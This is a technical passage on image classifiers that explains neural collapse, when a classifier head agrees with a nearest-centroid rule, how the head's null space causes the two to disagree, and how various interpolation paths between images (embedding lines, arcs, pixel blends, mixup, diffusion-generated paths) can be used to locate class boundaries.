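Papyan and colleagues based this on 480 trained networks. They used seven standard image collections, from handwritten digits to ImageNet, and three families of network (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet). For each of the 21 combinations, they tried 10 or 25 learning rates and kept the network with the lowest final test error. They trained for 300 or 350 passes through the data, with equal numbers of images per class and without the usual random crops and flips. To test the fourth property, they computed the centroids from training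 images and plotted the share of test images on which the head and the centroid rule disagreed. This share falls towards zero as training proceeds.

This is good evidence for those networks, but they are now outdated. On ImageNet, with 600 training images per class, their final test accuracy was between 50% and 64%, while several networks discussed later in this section exceed 80%. The conditions also favoured collapse, because a network can fit a fixed, balanced set of images much more tightly than a set that keeps changing.

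### When the two rules coincide

A short calculation shows which parts of neural collapse the equivalence needs. Let μ_G be the mean of the class centroids and v_k = μ_k − μ_G the centred centroid of class k. The squared distance from an embedding to a centroid expands to

‖z − μ_k‖² = ‖z − μ_G‖² − 2v_k·(z − μ_G) + ‖v_k‖²

The first term is the same for every class, so it cannot affect which centroid is nearest. If all the centred centroids have the same length, the last term drops out as well. The nearest centroid then belongs to the class with the largest value of

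v_k·(z − μ_G)

Now suppose the head's weights are proportional to the centred centroids, so that w_k = αv_k for some positive number α. The logit of class k is

s_k = αv_k·(z − μ_G) + (αv_k·μ_G + b_k)

The first part ranks the classes exactly as the centroid rule does. The part in brackets does not depend on the image. If it is the same for every class, it cannot change the ranking, and the classifier and the centroid rule agree on every possible embedding.

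The head and the centroid rule are therefore equivalent if the centred centroids have equal length, the head weights are proportional to them, and the biases equal a constant minus αv_k·μ_G. Equal length isn't strictly necessary, because biases that also subtract α‖v_k‖²/2 would make up for unequal lengths. The calculation doesn't use the equal angles or the tight clusters, so a head can match the centroid rule exactly when embeddings are widely scattered, or differ greatly from it when clusters are tight.

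The running example fails the second condition. Its centred centroids, (1.5, −1, −1) and (−1.5, 1, 1), have equal lengths, but its head weights are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Replacing the weights with the centred centroids makes the head's plane parallel to the centroid rule's plane, but the two don't coincide when the biases are zero. The head then switches where 3z₁ − 2z₂ − 2z₃ = 0, whereas the centroid rule switches where 3z₁ − 2z₂ − 2z₃ + 0.5 = 0. Biases of 0.25 for A and −0.25 for B make the planes coincide. The third condition requires these values because v_A·μ_G = −0.25.

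Papyan and colleagues prove that the first two properties of collapse imply the other two if the head is optimal for the embeddings it receives. For squared error, an older theorem gives the formula for the optimal head, which multiplies the centred centroids by the inverse of the embeddings' total covariance. If the scatter within classes has vanished, that covariance contains only the scatter between the centroids. Because the centroids are arranged symmetrically, this scatter is equal in every direction they span, so multiplying by its inverse only rescales them. The weights are then proportional to the centred centroids, and the biases given by the formula meet the third condition. A second proof covers cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. It uses a theorem about the solution that gradient descent approaches when a linear head can separate the classes perfectly.

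Both proofs assume complete collapse, and neither bounds the disagreement when collapse is partial. That has to come from measurement.

### Training images and held-out images

In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) asked whether the first property also holds for unseen images. They measured the average squared distance of embeddings from their own class mean, divided by the average squared distance of the class means from the overall mean. A value of zero means full collapse. They trained three kinds of network on five collections of small images until the training loss was almost zero.

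The ratio usually fell close to zero on the training images, but it never became negligible on the test images in any combination. It was smaller when each test embedding could gather around any of k points instead of its own class mean, but it still did not vanish. As the training set grew from 12,500 to 50,000 images, the test embeddings became tighter while the training embeddings became looser.

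Hui and colleagues also argue that full collapse on test images is practically impossible. If every new image landed exactly on the point for its correct class, the best possible label could be determined from the embedding alone. Their definition requires this for a training set of any size, even one of ten images.

They measured only the scatter of embeddings and did not compare the head with the centroid rule. Scatter alone does not make the two rules disagree, as the calculation above shows. If their planes still differ, scatter moves held-out images into the region between them, where the rules assign different labels. Test embeddings can therefore fail to collapse in their experiments even though the two rules come to agree on nearly all test images in Papyan and colleagues' experiments.

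Agreement on training images is also a poor test. Once the head classifies almost every training image correctly, agreeing with the head is nearly the same as being correct. Ben-Shaul and Dekel (2022), in *Nearest Class-Center Simplification through Intermediate Layers*, make this point about their own measurements. An agreement rate of 99.9% on training images mainly shows that those images form tight clusters, and tight clusters do little to determine where the boundaries lie, as the section on shared boundaries showed.

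Where collapse makes the centroid rule agree with the classifier head, it also reduces what a centroid comparison can add to the head's output. An embedding that sits exactly on its class centroid contains no information about the image beyond its label, so comparing it with the other centroids gives the same result for every image in that class. Hui and colleagues saw a related effect when they trained a network to tell animals from vehicles and then retrained it to distinguish eight kinds of animal and vehicle. The more the embeddings had collapsed on the first task, the lower the accuracy was on the second.

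### Earlier layers and unequal classes

Ben-Shaul and Dekel extended the comparison to every layer. They computed class centroids from the training images at each layer, assigned every image to the class with the nearest centroid, and counted how often that class differed from the network's final label. In ResNets trained on small images, the mismatch was generally lower in deeper layers, for both training and test images. They saw the same pattern in BERT, a language model, on four two-class text tasks. Hui and colleagues report a consistent preliminary result from a small network with three hidden layers, trained on 1,000 digits, in which the last layer collapsed earliest and most, and the first layer collapsed least.

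The network's boundary at an early layer is generally curved, so a low mismatch there gives little information about where that boundary lies, and a high mismatch doesn't indicate a problem with the network.

Ben-Shaul and Dekel also trained with a penalty that pulls embeddings towards their class mean in several layers. The penalty lowered the mismatch in almost all of them. Test accuracy rose from 54.1% to 56.7% on STL-10, a collection with few labeled photographs, and by less than 0.1 percentage points on two easier collections. They tuned the strength of the penalty on the test images, so these gains are probably overstated. The fall in mismatch is more relevant here because it shows that agreement depends partly on choices made in training.

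Most of this evidence comes from classes of equal size. Papyan and colleagues measured networks trained on balanced data and assumed balance in their proofs. When class sizes differ, the third condition is the first at risk, because a head can use its biases to favour common classes, which a centroid rule cannot do.

In the textbook case, the embeddings of each class scatter equally in all directions, with a variance of 1 per coordinate. The best head then has the same weights and biases as the centroid rule, except that it adds the logarithm of each class's frequency to that class's bias. If there are nine images of A for every image of B, this raises the margin of A over B by log 9, or about 2.2. The centroids in the running example are 4.12 apart, so the boundary shifts towards B by 2.2/4.12, or about 0.53. It then lies 1.53 from μ_B instead of 2.06. The head's boundary is still parallel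 to the centroid rule's, and the two rules classify every embedding between them differently.

Dividing the variance by 100 would also divide the shift by 100, so tight clusters reduce this kind of disagreement. When classes are unequal, training can also change how the centroids are arranged, which the calculation leaves out. To see how much of a disagreement comes from position alone, an analyst can add a constant to each class's centroid score, choose the constants that maximise agreement on one set of images, and measure agreement on another. A large improvement means the planes have similar directions but different positions.

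### Current pretrained networks

There is a general reason to doubt that large current networks have collapsed. Neural collapse occurs only after a network has fitted its training images. Hui and colleagues point out that networks trained on very large collections often complete less than one pass over the data, so they never reach that phase. Many image classifiers start from an encoder trained this way and are then trained briefly on the classes of interest.

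Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues (2025) report some direct measurements in *NEO*, which presents a method for adapting classifiers to degraded images. They tested three publicly available vision transformers fine-tuned on ImageNet. Vision transformers are networks that process an image as a sequence of patches.

| Network | Embedding size | Scatter within classes | Gap between head weights and centroids | Nearest-centroid score |
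|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Small | 384 | 0.607 | 1.197 | 0.852 |
| ViT-Base | 768 | 0.511 | 0.950 | 0.924 |
| ViT-Large | 1,024 | 0.464 | 1.207 | 0.907 |

Full collapse would bring the first two measures to zero and the last to one. Murphy and colleagues took the formulas from earlier work on language models. If the last column is an agreement rate, as the description of the property suggests, the head and the centroid rule disagree on about 15% of images for the smallest network, 8% for the middle one and 9% for the largest. Murphy and colleagues do not state whether the images came from the training set or were held out. If they were training images, the disagreement rates are probably lower than they would be on new images.

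An agreement rate of 92% among a thousand classes is far above chance, and centroids capture much of what these heads do. But even in ViT-Base the head weights are far from proportional to the centroids, so agreement on images does not show that the boundaries match. The largest network has the tightest classes but not the highest agreement, which fits the earlier calculation, though three networks are too few to separate the influences. These figures also do not separately measure agreement on small-margin images, where most of the disagreements probably lie.

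The same paper gives a reason to repeat the test whenever the type of image changes. Murphy and colleagues compared the embeddings of clean photographs with those of the same photographs after adding heavy artificial noise. For ViT-Base, the average cosine similarity between the two was −0.44. Much of the change was a shift shared by all images. Removing this shift raised the average to 0.51. Subtracting the mean of the noisy embeddings, which requires no clean images, raised it to 0.49.

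ViT-Base still labeled about 57% of the noisy images correctly without any adaptation. An embedding can thus point more than 90 degrees away from its clean version and keep its label, which suggests that much of the shift is in directions that have little effect on the head's decision. The same shift can still change the embedding's cosine similarity to centroids from clean photographs. A shift Δ changes the head's margin by (w_i − w_j)·Δ and the Euclidean centroid comparison by an amount proportional to (μ_i − μ_j)·Δ, and these need not match. An agreement rate measured on clean images may therefore not hold for noisy ones.

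Subtracting the mean also helped the classifier, raising ViT-Base's accuracy across 15 kinds of degradation from 55.6% to 59.2% with 512 unlabeled images of each kind. For images with reduced contrast, accuracy rose from 32.6% to 58.2%. Murphy and colleagues justify the method with neural collapse. Under full collapse, with balanced classes and a simplified model of training, the mean of the clean embeddings is zero. But the method also worked on networks that had only partly collapsed, so its success is weak evidence that a given network has fully collapsed.

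### The null space as a cause of disagreement

The two rules can disagree because of differences between embeddings that lie in the null space of the head. In the running example, the head assigns the embedding (3, 2, 4) to class A, but the centroid rule assigns it to B, whether it uses Euclidean distance or cosine similarity (0.89 with μ_B and 0.79 with μ_A). They disagree because the centroid rule uses the third coordinate and the head ignores it.

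Any embedding splits into two orthogonal parts, one that the head uses and one in the null space. By Pythagoras, the squared distance to a centroid is the sum of the squared distances in the two parts. If every class had the same average in the null space, that part would add the same amount to every squared distance and couldn't change which centroid is nearest. In the example, the third coordinate averages 1 for A and 3 for B, so it can change which centroid is nearest.

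A direct test is to remove the null part from every embedding and centroid and recompute the agreement rate. Without the third coordinate, the embedding is (3, 2) and the centroids are (4, 1) and (1, 3). The squared distances are now 2 and 5, so the centroid rule agrees with the head on A.

The remaining disagreement has other causes. With the null part removed, the centroid rule's boundary is 6z₁ − 4z₂ − 7 = 0, which still meets the head's boundary at about 11 degrees, so the null space accounts for about 20 of the original 31 degrees in this example. If an embedding's first two coordinates are (1.5, 1.2), the head assigns it to A and the centroid rule assigns it to B, whatever its third coordinate is.

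A head with 1,000 weight vectors in a space of 384 dimensions (ViT-Small) or 768 (ViT-Base) normally responds to every direction, so it has no null space. The disagreement that Murphy and colleagues measured in these models must therefore come almost entirely from directions that the head uses but weights differently from the centroid rule. A near-null direction, which changes the logits only slightly, can cause the same problem as a true null direction. Under full neural collapse, the centroids can't introduce either problem, because the centred centroids are proportional to the head's weights and have no null component.

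### What lies in the null space

The null space may hold information about the class that the head does not use. If it holds only noise, the disagreement it causes can be filtered out. *Make it SING* (Yadid, Levi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding out what the null space contains.

Yadid and colleagues first applied singular value decomposition, which ranks directions by how strongly a matrix scales them, to the weights of the classifier head. This separates the directions in embedding space that affect the logits from those that do not, called null directions. Subtracting the null part of an embedding z gives a second embedding with the same logits, so any difference in meaning between the two has no effect on the classifier's output. As a check, they moved embeddings by equal distances in null and random directions. The null moves left the logits almost unchanged, and the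 random ones did not.

The second step was to describe the difference in words. They trained a linear map, the translator, to predict an image's CLIP embedding from its classifier embedding. Because CLIP also embeds text, they could compare a translated embedding with a phrase such as "an image of a jellyfish". The translator's output had an average cosine similarity of 0.895 with the true CLIP embedding, and more complex translators reached only 0.905 at most.

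Two angles in CLIP's space then summarise each pair of embeddings. The image score, the angle between the two translated embeddings, measures how much the overall content has changed. The attribute score is the change in the angle to a chosen text, usually the name of the true class. A classifier that responds to the class but not to background or pose should have high image scores and attribute scores near zero. Yadid and colleagues describe changes below roughly 10 degrees in image score and 3 degrees in attribute score as barely perceptible. In their illustration, a pair with scores of 36.2 and 11.3 degrees looks clearly different.

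They applied this to five ImageNet classifiers, using 10,000 embeddings from each. DinoViT, a vision transformer with an encoder pretrained on unlabeled images, had the highest ratio of image score to attribute score. ResNeXt-101, a ResNet variant pretrained on weakly labeled photographs, had the lowest. Replacing CLIP with another vision-language model did not change the order of the five classifiers.

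Removing the null part typically changed DinoViT's attribute score by less than 1 degree. ResNet50 had larger changes that varied more between classes, with porcupines and sports cars among the worst. The classes that lost the most in one network did not reliably lose the most in the other, so the effect depends more on the network than on the subject of the photographs.

In a further experiment, they pushed embeddings of sports cars towards "an image of a jellyfish", but only within the null space, so the head gave each altered embedding the same logits as the original sports car. They chose the size of each step so that the image score was 40 degrees for every network. The attribute score changed by 12.0 degrees for ResNet50, 12.4 for EfficientNet, 11.2 for ResNeXt-101, 9.2 for a second ResNet variant and 5.0 for DinoViT.

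Yadid and colleagues conclude that ResNet50 leaks class information into its null space and that DinoViT mostly does not. The size of the null space could also explain at least part of this difference. In their code, DinoViT's embedding has 1,024 numbers, so with 1,000 classes its null space may have as few as 24 dimensions. ResNet50's embedding has 2,048 numbers, and at least 1,048 of its dimensions are null, more than half the space. Removing half of an embedding should change more than removing a fortieth of it. Fixing the image score at 40 degrees makes the jellyfish comparison fairer, but a larger null space still has more directions in which to move towards a jellyfish. Comparing networks with null spaces of equal size would separate the two explanations.

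The translator is another source of doubt. Its cosine of 0.895 corresponds to an angular error of about 27 degrees, which is larger than any of the attribute scores. Much of that error probably affects both members of a pair alike and cancels in the difference. But the translator was trained on ordinary embeddings, and removing an embedding's null part or adding a large step to it may produce something unlike any of them. Yadid and colleagues use the pictures accompanying the results, which an image generator made from the translated embeddings, only as illustrations.

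They did not compare any head with a centroid rule, so a leak in their sense suggests a source of disagreement but does not establish how often the two disagree. If the null space of ResNet50 holds information about porcupines, the porcupine centroid probably differs from the others there, and a centroid rule would use that information while the head could not. An analyst with labeled images can test whether the information is useful by finding the images where removing the null part ends the disagreement, then counting how often the centroid rule had chosen the true class before the removal. If it was usually right, the head discards useful information, but if it was usually wrong, the null part was causing errors in the centroid rule, and leaving it out gives a better description of the classifier.

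## Choosing a path between two images

The path probe doesn't use centroids, but it requires the analyst to choose a path between two photographs. A pixel path blends the photographs and passes each blend through the whole network. An embedding path interpolates directly between their embeddings and applies only the classifier's head to the points in between. A generated path uses an image generator to produce the intermediate pictures, which the classifier then labels. The embedding path requires the least computation, but it also adds the least information when the embeddings come from the last hidden layer.

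### Straight lines in the last hidden layer

Let z_a and z_b be the embeddings of the two images. The point a fraction t of the way along the straight line between them is z(t) = (1−t)z_a + t·z_b, and its logit for class k is

w_k·z(t) + b_k = (1−t)(w_k·z_a + b_k) + t(w_k·z_b + b_k)

The bias can be split between the two brackets because 1−t and t add up to 1. Each bracket is the logit at one end of the path, so every logit changes linearly with t.

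Because the head's decision regions are convex, the line cannot re-enter a class's region after leaving it. The head therefore predicts each class on at most one interval of the line, so with C classes the label changes at most C − 1 times.

The margin between two classes is linear as well. If it is m_a > 0 at the first image and m_b < 0 at the second, it reaches zero at

t* = m_a / (m_a + |m_b|)

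In the running example, suppose the two embeddings are (5, 1, 0) and (1, 4, 2). The margins of A over B are 4 and −3, so t* = 4/7, or about 0.57. The embedding at t* is (2.71, 2.71, 1.14), where the logits for A and B are equal. Changing the last coordinate of the second embedding from 2 to 200 would leave t* at 4/7, since the third coordinate lies in the head's null space.

The endpoint logits therefore determine every label along the line, and the path adds no information. A crossing at 0.57 means that the first image has a somewhat larger margin than the second, but it doesn't describe any pictures that might lie between them.

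A graph of the class probabilities can hide this, because its steepness depends on the size of the logits but looks like a measure of how sharp the boundary is. With margins of 4 and −3, the probability of A falls from 90% to 10% over 63% of the path. Multiplying every logit by ten leaves t* unchanged but shortens the same fall to 6% of the path.

The line does allow an easy comparison with the centroid rule, whose Euclidean boundary is also flat. The expression 6z₁ − 4z₂ − 4z₃ + 1 equals 27 at the first embedding and −17 at the second, so the centroid rule switches at 27/44, or 0.61. It would therefore misplace the head's boundary by about 4% of the distance between the two embeddings.

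### An unrelated class in the middle

The formula for t* gives the point where two logits tie, but a third logit may be higher there. Suppose the head also has a class C with weights (0.5, 0.5, 0) and bias 0.5. Its logit is always 0.5 above the average of the other two.

| t | Logit of A | Logit of B | Logit of C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 3.50 | A |
| 0.43 | 3.29 | 2.29 | 3.29 | A and C tie |
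| 0.57 | 2.71 | 2.71 | 3.21 | C |
| 0.71 | 2.14 | 3.14 | 3.14 | B and C tie |
| 1 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 3.00 | B |

Class C is the most probable class from t = 0.43 to t = 0.71. Where A and B tie, softmax gives C a probability of 45% and A and B 27% each.

Suppose A is rose, B is tulip and C is sunflower. Sunflower has the highest logit partway along the path from rose to tulip, even though its logit falls all along the path. It is the runner-up at both ends, and it leads in between only because the rose logit drops below it before the tulip logit rises above it. The sunflower prediction therefore doesn't show that a rose turning into a tulip looks like a sunflower on the way.

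Checking the logits at t*, where A and B tie, is enough to tell whether a third class has the highest logit anywhere on the line. If a third class's logit is below A's both at the start and at t*, it is below A's everywhere in between, because both logits are linear along the line. The same argument with B covers the rest of the line.

### Arcs on a sphere

Some analysts prefer an arc to a line. They scale both embeddings to unit length, giving u_a and u_b with an angle θ between them, and follow the shortest route on the sphere:

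u(t) = [sin((1−t)θ)/sin θ]·u_a + [sin(tθ)/sin θ]·u_b

This is spherical linear interpolation, or "slerp". It is popular for images largely because of diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture in many small steps. Saito and Matsubara's *Image Interpolation with Score-based Riemannian Metrics of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that slerp preserves the length of the noisy images and assumes they follow a normal distribution. In a space of many dimensions, independent samples from that distribution have nearly equal lengths and are nearly perpendicular, so the midpoint of a straight line between two of them is about 29% shorter than either end. Diffusion models see little noise of that length in training. The embeddings of an ordinary classifier aren't guaranteed to be distributed this way, although an arc is easier to justify for an encoder like CLIP, which is trained on unit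 vectors.

If the head has no biases, the arc and the straight line meet the boundary in the same direction from the origin. Rescaling an embedding then multiplies all its logits by the same positive number, which keeps their order. Every point on the arc is a rescaled point on the line, so both paths pass through the same classes in the same order, but at different values of t. With classes A and B alone, both paths cross the boundary in the direction (19, 19, 8), the line at t = 0.57 and the arc at t = 0.55. Most of the difference comes from scaling the endpoints to unit length, since a straight line between the two unit vectors crosses at t = 0.545.

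Biases break this agreement, because shrinking an embedding shrinks w_k·z but not b_k. Suppose class C is restored with its bias of 0.5. At unit length, the first embedding is (0.98, 0.20, 0), and its logits are 0.98 for A, 0.20 for B and 1.09 for C. The second is also classified as C. C has the highest logit at every point on the arc, so a path from an image labeled A to an image labeled B never passes through either class. Applying the slerp formula to the unscaled embeddings gives C the stretch from 0.45 to 0.72, close to the result for the line. Before using an arc with a head that has biases, an analyst should check that the scaled endpoints keep their labels. With biases, an arc can also leave a class and return to it, which a straight line in this layer cannot do.

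### Lines in earlier layers

If the line is drawn in an earlier layer, the blended values pass through nonlinear layers before they reach the head, so the endpoint logits no longer determine the logits along the line.

The earlier toy encoder, with logits p² for A and q for B, shows the difference. On a line between the inputs (−2, 1) and (2, 1), the logit of A is (4t − 2)² and the logit of B stays at 1. The label is A until t = 0.25, B between t = 0.25 and t = 0.75, and then A again. In the last layer, both inputs have the same embedding, (4, 1), so the line between them is a single point with a single label.

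Interpolating along a line between two hidden states in an earlier layer tests how the remaining layers process a mixture of the two. The resulting label alone doesn't show whether any picture could produce that mixture.

### Blending the pixels

A pixel path avoids the problem of unreachable embeddings, because every blend (1−t)x_a + t·x_b is an image. There is no formula for t*, so the analyst has to run the network at many values of t to find it.

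But pictures halfway along the path look odd because both originals show through each other. *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022), which presents a method for explaining a classifier's decision by gradually replacing parts of a picture, warns that such blends are far from natural images and that a classifier may put them in totally different classes. The paper compares this with human vision, where a person half-blended into a photograph of a hallway looks like a ghost, and nobody would say that a person is 50% present. The method therefore pushes each pixel towards one picture or the other. This removes the ghosts, but cutting between two pictures can introduce edges that neither had.

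Blending also lowers contrast. If the two pictures have equal contrast and their light and dark areas are unrelated, the blend has √((1−t)² + t²) times their contrast, which is 71% at the midpoint. Tests by Murphy and colleagues showed that changing contrast alone can change labels, although they may have reduced it by a different amount. As a control, an analyst can stretch each blend to the contrast of the original pictures, clip any values outside the valid range, and see whether the crossing point moves.

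Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, blended random pairs of CIFAR-10 training images and counted a "miss" whenever the network's predicted label matched neither original's. These misses are the pixel version of the third class in the example above, and they occurred in an ordinarily trained network. On a pixel path, unlike a path in the last layer, the third class need not be a strong runner-up at either end.

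*Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks* (2024) reports that even between two images of the same class there is generally a barrier, a stretch of blends on which the network's error rises. Adjusting the path gave simple routes around the barrier on which the error stayed low. If a network stops predicting "rose" partway along a pixel path between two roses, that is therefore poor evidence that it recognises two separate kinds of rose.

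### Networks trained on blends

Zhang and colleagues were studying blends in order to train on them. Their method, mixup, replaces the training images and labels with

x̃ = λx_i + (1−λ)x_j and ỹ = λy_i + (1−λ)y_j

where y_i is a list with a 1 for the right class and 0 for the rest, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. A picture that is 70% rose and 30% tulip gets the label "70% rose, 30% tulip". The aim was to make the network behave linearly between training examples. On CIFAR-10, mixup cut the error of one ResNet from 5.6% to 4.2%, and the trained network had fewer misses between images. These are results from 2017, but the technique spread widely, so an analyst should find out whether the network under study was trained this way.

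If it was, the training largely dictates the shape of a pixel path. A network that met mixup's targets exactly would give the first image's class a probability of 1−t and the second's a probability of t. The margin between them would be

log((1−t)/t)

which is zero at t = 0.5 for every pair of images from different classes. Rose to tulip would cross at the midpoint, and so would rose to truck. A real network only approximates its targets, especially on new images, but the closer it comes, the less a crossing near 0.5 indicates about the two pictures.

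The same formula bears on a disagreement about what mixup makes linear. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for more research centred on ideas, expects the logits in mixup-trained networks to vary roughly linearly along a blend and proposes testing this on real models, including ones trained with corrupted labels. Mensink and Mettes (2023), in *Infinite Class Mixup*, object that mixup enforces linear behaviour only indirectly, because it blends labels as probabilities. The formula supports their objection, though both can be nearly right, because the logits can look linear near the middle of the blend but should not towards the ends. Extending the slope at the midpoint predicts a margin of 1.2 at t = 0.2, where the formula gives 1.39, and a margin of 1.8 at t = 0.05, where the formula gives 2.94.

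Mensink and Mettes propose giving each blend its own target class, with weight vector λw_i + (1−λ)w_j. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, a ResNet reached 77.9% accuracy with this method, 77.3% with mixup and 76.5% with neither. Accuracy doesn't measure whether the logits along a path became more linear, which a user of the probe would need to know.

In *Pushing Boundaries*, Fisher, Meng and Papyan (2024) looked at where blended training images land in the last hidden layer. They used a wide ResNet and a vision transformer on three small-image datasets, and projected the embeddings of three classes at a time onto a plane. When the networks were trained without mixup, the area between the classes was noisy and full of near-even blends. When they were trained with mixup, blends of two images from one class clustered around that class's weight direction, and blends across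 classes formed narrow channels along the decision boundary.

Those channels are not the straight lines between class means that they had expected. They did see simple averages when they trained mixup with squared error instead of the usual cross-entropy loss. A pixel path and a straight embedding path between the same two images can therefore take different routes through the last layer, even in a network trained on blends. In some of their plots, the blends were also sparse near the pure classes and dense near the middle. The formula above would produce this pattern, since the margin changes about five times as fast at t = 0.05 as at the midpoint.

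In 2019, Verma, Lamb and colleagues extended the technique to hidden layers in *Manifold Mixup*. For each batch, they picked a layer at random, ran two sets of images up to it, blended the hidden values and the labels in the same proportion, and passed the result through the rest of the network. They then used the error to adjust all the weights, including those before the blending layer. They also proved that a flexible enough network can match all the blended targets if the layer has at least d − 1 dimensions for d classes, and that everything after the layer then acts as a linear map.

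In that ideal case, a line drawn in the earlier layer would be as predictable as one in the last layer. The theorem's linear map outputs the label shares directly, without a softmax, so the crossing would again fall at 0.5 for every pair. Trained networks only partly reached this ideal. In small networks trained on handwritten digits, Verma and colleagues measured how much the hidden values of each class spread outside their main direction, and found 78.7 with ordinary training, 66.9 with mixup and 41.0 with Manifold Mixup. Hidden-layer training therefore reduces this spread, and a smooth path in such a network is partly evidence of that training.

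Having fewer unrelated classes on the path is not always an improvement either, because training may have suppressed a third class that ought to appear there. A blend of two classes can look like a genuine member of a third, and mixup then trains the network to label it a mixture of the first two, a problem known as manifold intrusion. *Mixup Regularization* (2025) shows this in a toy problem, where both mixup and its hidden-layer version blurred the boundary between two classes and moved it away from the one that had generated the data.

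### Paths drawn by an image generator

A generator can replace the ghosted images with plausible pictures. The usual method with a diffusion model is to run the model backwards to turn each photograph into a noisy version of itself, interpolate between the two noisy versions, and run the model forwards to turn each intermediate point into a picture. The classifier then labels these pictures. They are closer to real photographs than the ghosted images are, but the result also depends on the generator and on how the analyst uses it.

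Saito and Matsubara (2025), in *Be Tangential to Manifold*, used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to compare several ways of carrying out the second step. They tested lines, arcs, a route from *Probability Density Geodesics in Image Diffusion Latent Space* (2025) that favours noise to which the model assigns high probability, and NAO, which adjusts the length of the noise vector. Their own route bends to follow the surface on which realistic images lie. They estimated the surface's orientation by measuring how the model's denoising direction responds to small changes in the noise.

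| Route through the noise | Distance from real animal faces (FID) | Error at the endpoints (× 1,000) | Pixel error in the middle video frame (× 1,000) | Perceptual error in the middle video frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 119.6 | 2.05 | 12.1 | 0.590 |
| Arc | 26.1 | 2.05 | 15.4 | 0.487 |
| NAO | 71.5 | 40.18 | 108.2 | 0.679 |
| Probable noise | 25.8 | 1.97 | 13.3 | 0.334 |
| Along the surface | 21.0 | 1.96 | 8.8 | 0.318 |

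Lower is better in every column. FID compares the statistics of generated and real pictures. In the video test, the endpoints were the first and third of three consecutive frames, so the second frame was the correct midpoint.

The routes differ in ways that could easily affect a classifier. Straight lines gave blurry pictures, the probable-noise route smoothed away fine detail, and NAO added vivid textures that the originals lacked. The ranking also depends on the measure. In the video test, the line had higher perceptual error than the arc but lower pixel error, probably because a blurred guess is rarely far off at any one pixel. Saito and Matsubara scored picture quality, not class labels, so their results don't show how far a crossing point would shift between routes.

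None of these methods reproduces the original photographs exactly, and NAO's squared error (endpoint column) was about 20 times that of the others. This matters for any probe because a generated path runs between two reconstructions, so the analyst should confirm that the classifier gives the reconstructions the same labels as the photographs.

The video test also has an advantage over a probe because a true middle picture exists between two frames a moment apart, but not between a rose and a truck. For the animal faces, Saito and Matsubara selected pairs that were similar. *Probability Density Geodesics in Image Diffusion Latent Space* includes failures in which its path could not smoothly connect images that differed greatly in appearance or meaning, and others in which the sequence was smooth but made no physical sense, such as a mountain becoming a roof line. Probing a boundary between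 classes often requires such dissimilar pairs.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 represents a text prompt as 77 rows of 768 numbers, so interpolating between two prompts also requires a less obvious choice of which row of one to pair with which row of the other. Karris, Flores and colleagues (2025) point out in *Which Way from B to A* that the order of the rows does not affect the picture. Suppose one prompt has the rows 0 and 10 and another has the rows 10 and 0. Both produce the same picture, so it should stay the same along the path between them. But pairing the rows in the order given makes both rows 5 at the midpoint, which may produce an entirely different picture.

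Karris and colleagues compared three ways of pairing rows on 10,000 pairs of captions: the original order, a random order, and the order that minimises the total squared distance between paired rows. They fixed the random seed, so all three paths had identical endpoint images. The distance-minimising pairing gave smoother sequences overall. Its advantage over the original order was clearer for similar captions, and for dissimilar ones the difference was not statistically significant. In some examples, chosen because the paths differed a lot, the other pairings introduced objects that belonged to neither caption. A classifier would have labeled those objects correctly, so an analyst might have reported that an unrelated class lay on the boundary when the row order had introduced it.

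An unexpected class can also be what the generator was meant to produce. In *Vibe Spaces for Creatively Connecting and Expressing Visual Concepts*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) set out to make creative hybrids, and their blend of a violinist and a guitarist holds a lute. They report that straight lines between distant concepts in spaces like CLIP's give incoherent or ghosted pictures. Their method instead learns a space of about six dimensions from the two images, matches regions between them, and draws a straight line in that space. It then translates the line into CLIP features, which a fixed generator renders. Additional example images can strengthen or suppress particular attributes. Each step helps determine what the middle picture contains before the classifier is applied.

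The value of t on a generated path has no meaning outside that path, because spacing the same pictures differently could move the crossing from 0.4 to 0.6 without changing any label. An analyst can usefully report the last picture before the label changes and the first one after it.

### Turning an embedding back into a picture

Drawing a path between embeddings and then making a picture for each point on it might combine the advantages of both approaches. *Playing with Vision Embeddings*, a personal blog post, shows how this can work with a version of DINOv3 whose embeddings have 384 numbers. The method adjusts a picture until its embedding points in nearly the same direction as a target embedding. Random crops and a penalty on abrupt pixel changes keep the method from producing meaningless noise that matches the target.

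Many pictures share almost the same embedding, so the same target can produce different pictures. Four runs from one photograph of mountains gave four different scenes. The generated pictures tended to be more saturated than the originals and to misplace or duplicate objects, which the post attributes largely to the image-making process. Combinations were even less predictable, and the formula for the arc does not determine whether two objects merge or one lies on the other. Halfway along an arc from "corn kernels" to "triumphal arch", the picture was an arch made of corn, but halfway from corn to screws it was screws lying on corn.

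These pictures illustrate an embedding path, but classifying them with the same network is circular. The better a picture matches its target z(t), the closer its logits are to w_k·z(t) + b_k, which can already be calculated from the endpoints. If the picture gets a different label from the target, the most likely reason is an imperfect match. An analyst can check by passing the picture through the encoder again and comparing the result with the target. When the head has biases, the comparison should include length as well as direction, because a picture optimised for direction alone can match the target's direction and still fall in another class.

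## Finding and reading the point where the class changes

On a straight line through the last hidden layer, the endpoint logits determine every point where the label changes. On any other path, an analyst has to search for these points, and can miss some because the search evaluates the network at a limited number of positions.

### Searching a path

The same procedure works for pixel paths and generated paths:

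1. Choose evenly spaced values of t from 0 to 1, produce the image at each one, and pass it through the whole network.
2. Record every logit, the embedding, and its distance or cosine similarity to every class centroid.
3. Add points wherever the grid might have missed a crossing, using the check in the next subsection.
4. Wherever two neighbouring points have different labels, bisect the interval between them: evaluate the midpoint, keep the half whose ends still have different labels, and repeat.

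If the midpoint's label matches neither end, a third class lies between them, and each half contains a change that needs its own search. Recording only the margin between the two endpoint classes is therefore not enough. The centroid rule has its own crossings, which the analyst can find by bisecting its labels in the same way.

A grid with a spacing of 0.01 takes 101 evaluations, and seven halvings then narrow each crossing to an interval of less than 0.0001. A path with three label changes therefore takes about 122 evaluations, most of them for the grid.

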